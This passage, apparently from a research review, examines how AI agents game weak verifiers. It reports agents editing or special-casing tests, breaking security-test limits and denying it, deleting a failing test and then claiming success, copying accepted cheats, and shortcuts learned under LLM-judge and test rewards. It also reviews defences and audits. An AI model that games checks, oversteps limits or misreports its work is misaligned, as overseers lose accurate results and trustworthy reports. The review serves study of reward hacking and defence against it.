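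Such a checker can still be a weak verifier. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two of the problems, explaining that the verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom). The verifiers could have rejected a correct solution. This error is hard to notice for an open problem because there is no known solution to test the checker on.

Other checkers in the benchmark have the opposite weakness, because the rules allow them to accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. No checker of this type can confirm that the required object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a system could search forever on those without finding a solution or getting confirmation that none exists.

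Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these difficulties. It contains 68 Erdős problems, and for each one a system has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so nobody has to write a new checker for each problem.

A human still had to read the statements. Fifty came from a public library of formal conjectures, and where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Bloom is an expert on these problems and runs the website that lists them, so this is about as good as a human check gets, but it is still one person's reading, and the kernel can't detect mistakes in it.

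With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored zero. These scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results not yet in Lean's library. Comparator rightly rejects the incomplete proof, but the idea behind it may be correct.

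## When the generator aims at the check instead of the task

Barring a bug, Lean's kernel rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many a generator submits. A weak verifier accepts some wrong outputs, and its error rate describes only the outputs it was tested on. A loop that searches, repairs or trains against the verifier shifts the outputs towards whatever passes, including wrong outputs that the verifier misses. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating when an agent breaks an explicit rule to pass.

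Pressure to pass the check can come from selection, adaptation within a task, or training. In selection, a loop draws many candidates and keeps the one with the best verdict. In adaptation, feedback reveals what the verifier checks, and the generator revises its output to match. In training, a developer uses the verdict as a reward, and the learned behavior can carry over to new tasks.

### When the highest score wins

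Selection alone can defeat a verifier that looks accurate on ordinary outputs. Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs are correct and score 0.9, and 79% are plainly wrong and score 0.2. The remaining 1% contain an error that raises their score to 1.0. With a passing score of 0.5, the verifier accepts every correct output and only 1 in 80 wrong ones, so 95% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

| Outputs drawn | Correct, if the loop returns the first to pass | Correct, if the loop returns the highest score |
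|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 86% | 81% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% |
| 500 | 95% | under 1% |

A larger search is more likely to include one of the rare wrong outputs that the verifier scores above every correct one. This can happen even when the generator isn't aiming at the check.

Iyengar proves in general that, as the number of samples grows, the success rate of picking the highest-scoring output approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. That share can also be higher than the verifier's overall precision, which may be why picking the top score worked well for software patches. A developer planning a large search should therefore measure precision among the highest-scoring outputs.

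### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents satisfy a check at the expense of the task. They had an LLM alter the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written description. For example, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A correct program then fails the tests, so an agent can pass only by disobeying these instructions.

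GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming exercises with one wrong expected value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

Feedback helped the models both solve problems honestly and cheat. Letting the models submit several times, with reports of failed tests, raised their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

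The wording of the task had a much larger effect. On the contradictory exercises, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strict prompt, which included an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Some responses to the looser prompts are arguably not cheating, because the loosest prompt called for a function that follows the description and passes all the tests, which is impossible, and didn't specify which should take priority.

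Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. On the contradictory SWE-bench problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. If a loop can end only with a pass, an agent given an impossible task has no honest way to finish, which is another reason to allow abstention.

### Cheating rates on other tasks

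Impossible tests are an extreme case, and the models in that study are more than a year old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

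These figures include behavior other than fooling a verifier. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion would have passed a check that measured only free space. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge borderline cases.

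Some leading models have cheated at higher rates in security tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which each model had 475 attempts to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most models did not admit to breaking the limits when asked, so an agent's own account of its work is a weak check on cheating.

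*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 security tasks. Without a warning against cheating, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so about 63% of the passes were legitimate. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the internet for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

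This seems less common in everyday coding, at least in its severe forms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work and then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

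In many systems, agents can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when that work includes a cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against tailoring code to the tests. It could follow the rule by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or by stopping and reporting the fault.

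When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

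Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection is somewhat too strong, because 34% is far below 94%, although the two figures come from different set-ups. But 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone, probably because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a faulty test that no correct program can pass. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

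Warnings from other agents did reduce cheating. In teams where one member had cheated and the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### An LLM judge as the reward

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how training can change a judge's error rates. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school-level word problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted, and measured its real accuracy against the answer key, which was not used in training.

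| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that a panel of three judges accepted | 44% | 55% |

Acceptance rose by 22 points while accuracy stayed the same. The judge's precision, already poor at about 28%, fell to about 21%, hardly better than it would be if every answer were accepted. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge did not become more lenient. The problem therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as rewards, not from training itself.

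The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges, each from a different model family, approved it. Shared errors explain only a small part of the panel's failure. After training, all three judges accepted wrong answers more often, even though only one had supplied the rewards. If their errors had been independent at those higher rates, the panel would still have accepted 47% of wrong answers.

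These results come from a deliberately difficult setting in which the generator had to answer without writing out its reasoning. When it could write out its reasoning, 76–88% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9–13 points instead of 74. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest on hard tasks. Zhou also found the same divergence without training when using the judge to select among several answers.

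Judges can also approve answers with no real content. Zhou cites a 2025 study in which trivial pieces of text made strong judges accept wrong answers, and another that made judges more resistant to such text. Such fixes address superficial tricks, but training in Zhou's experiment produced tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic, which a filter for empty text would not have caught.

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to recalculate the answer with the generator's in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the generator's. When this second version was used as the reward, false acceptances stayed at zero throughout training.

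A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. In this experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the generator got wrong. The method offers much less protection on problems the judge can't solve, and it needs answers short enough to compare, which rules out most essays and designs.

### Tests as the reward

Training against a deterministic check can also teach shortcuts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model sees several trains and has to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The usual check tests only whether the output gives every train the right direction, so it accepts the list.

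Helff and colleagues evaluated each output a second time, on a logically equivalent puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The GPT-4 models produced none.

Those models differ in many ways, so a training experiment is better evidence of the cause. Two copies of the same model were trained identically except for the check that determined the reward. The copy trained with the usual check increasingly passed it while failing the renamed version, whereas the copy trained with the renamed puzzles as its check showed almost no gap between the two.

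A check on equivalent variants catches only outputs that depend on what the designer changed. A rule that fits these particular trains by coincidence would still pass the check after the renaming. The designer also needs to find changes that don't alter the correct answer, which is easy for named trains but harder for a web application. Helff and colleagues tested only this type of puzzle.

Formal checks have a similar weakness. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage reinforcement learning, describes work by Tan on program verification in which weak specifications let models get a higher share of their programs verified without implementing the intended solutions. Tan's results support removing tasks with weak specifications from training, but someone has to recognise which specifications are too weak.

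Training with faulty tests doesn't always lead a model to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises from MBPP, using either the original tests or the extra ones from MBPP+ as the reward. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.2 percentage points better on new exercises than the one trained with the original tests. With the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

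This looks like selection of errors the model already made. One possible reason for the difference from the train puzzles is that listing the trains works on every puzzle, while each set of Python tests has its own gaps, so there is no general trick to learn. The small model and short training may also matter. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

### Isolated and hidden tests

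The simplest defence is to stop the generator from changing the check. Zhang, Jia and colleagues point to Countdown-Code, a test environment in which models can rewrite the tests and the code that applies them, and to DSec, a system that restricts access to files and networks during training. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. Agents could still read the tests, though, and write code tailored to their inputs.

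*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing task success. These figures imply that the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

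Long tasks give agents more time to look for weaknesses in the checks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take many hours, agents tried to get around them in 15 of 20 audited tasks. None of the attempts earned a reward, which shows that careful isolation can stop such attempts from succeeding. The attempts used 5–45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so a tight budget may make cheating relatively attractive.

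Hiding the tests, a stricter measure, reduced successful cheating almost to zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but agents also solved fewer of the original problems. A compromise is to show some tests and hide the rest. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered features one at a time, while the hidden ones combined them.

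Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43–48 points lower on the hidden tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. More rounds of search did not close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap. That goes too far, because an agent that tries but fails to make two features work together produces the same gap as one that memorises answers. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits lack of skill at least as well as gaming. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the program, because the program fails either way.

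Hidden tests can also miss cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests added very little to an LLM judge, which was highly effective in clear cases. If the loop reports hidden test failures to the generator, or uses the results to pick the best of many programs, the tests are no longer hidden and become part of the target.

### Measuring again and reading what passed

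False-acceptance rates depend on the generator, as Iyengar found for unit tests, so they need to be measured again for each new model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues recommend reassessing a learned judge as the generator changes during training. They cite ARES, a method that searches for outputs on which both the generator and the judge fail, uses them to repair the judge, and then resumes training. This corrects only the failures that the search finds.

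Some weaknesses can be detected before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or running it on many generated outputs to expose faults. In Zhang's study of the Python exercises, 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model were enough to predict where false acceptances would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such tests can find existing gaps but not errors the generator will learn to make later.

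People can also audit accepted outputs, either all of them or a random share, as in Selective Strong Verification. An audit can identify both wrong outputs that passed a check and correct outputs that failed one. In Zhang's study, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests, but an audit found that only about 48% of them were actually wrong.

Audits miss cheating that the reviewer can't recognise. LLM monitors in *ImpossibleBench* detected 86–89% of cheating on short exercises but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench problems. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful cheat that its automated transcript review flagged, but they did not give the unflagged runs the same check. NIST warns that some cheating may have escaped detection. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the security benchmark Cybench, while the later audit found it in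 37.1% of passes. The two used different models and counted different things, but a low figure from an audit may partly reflect what the audit could detect.
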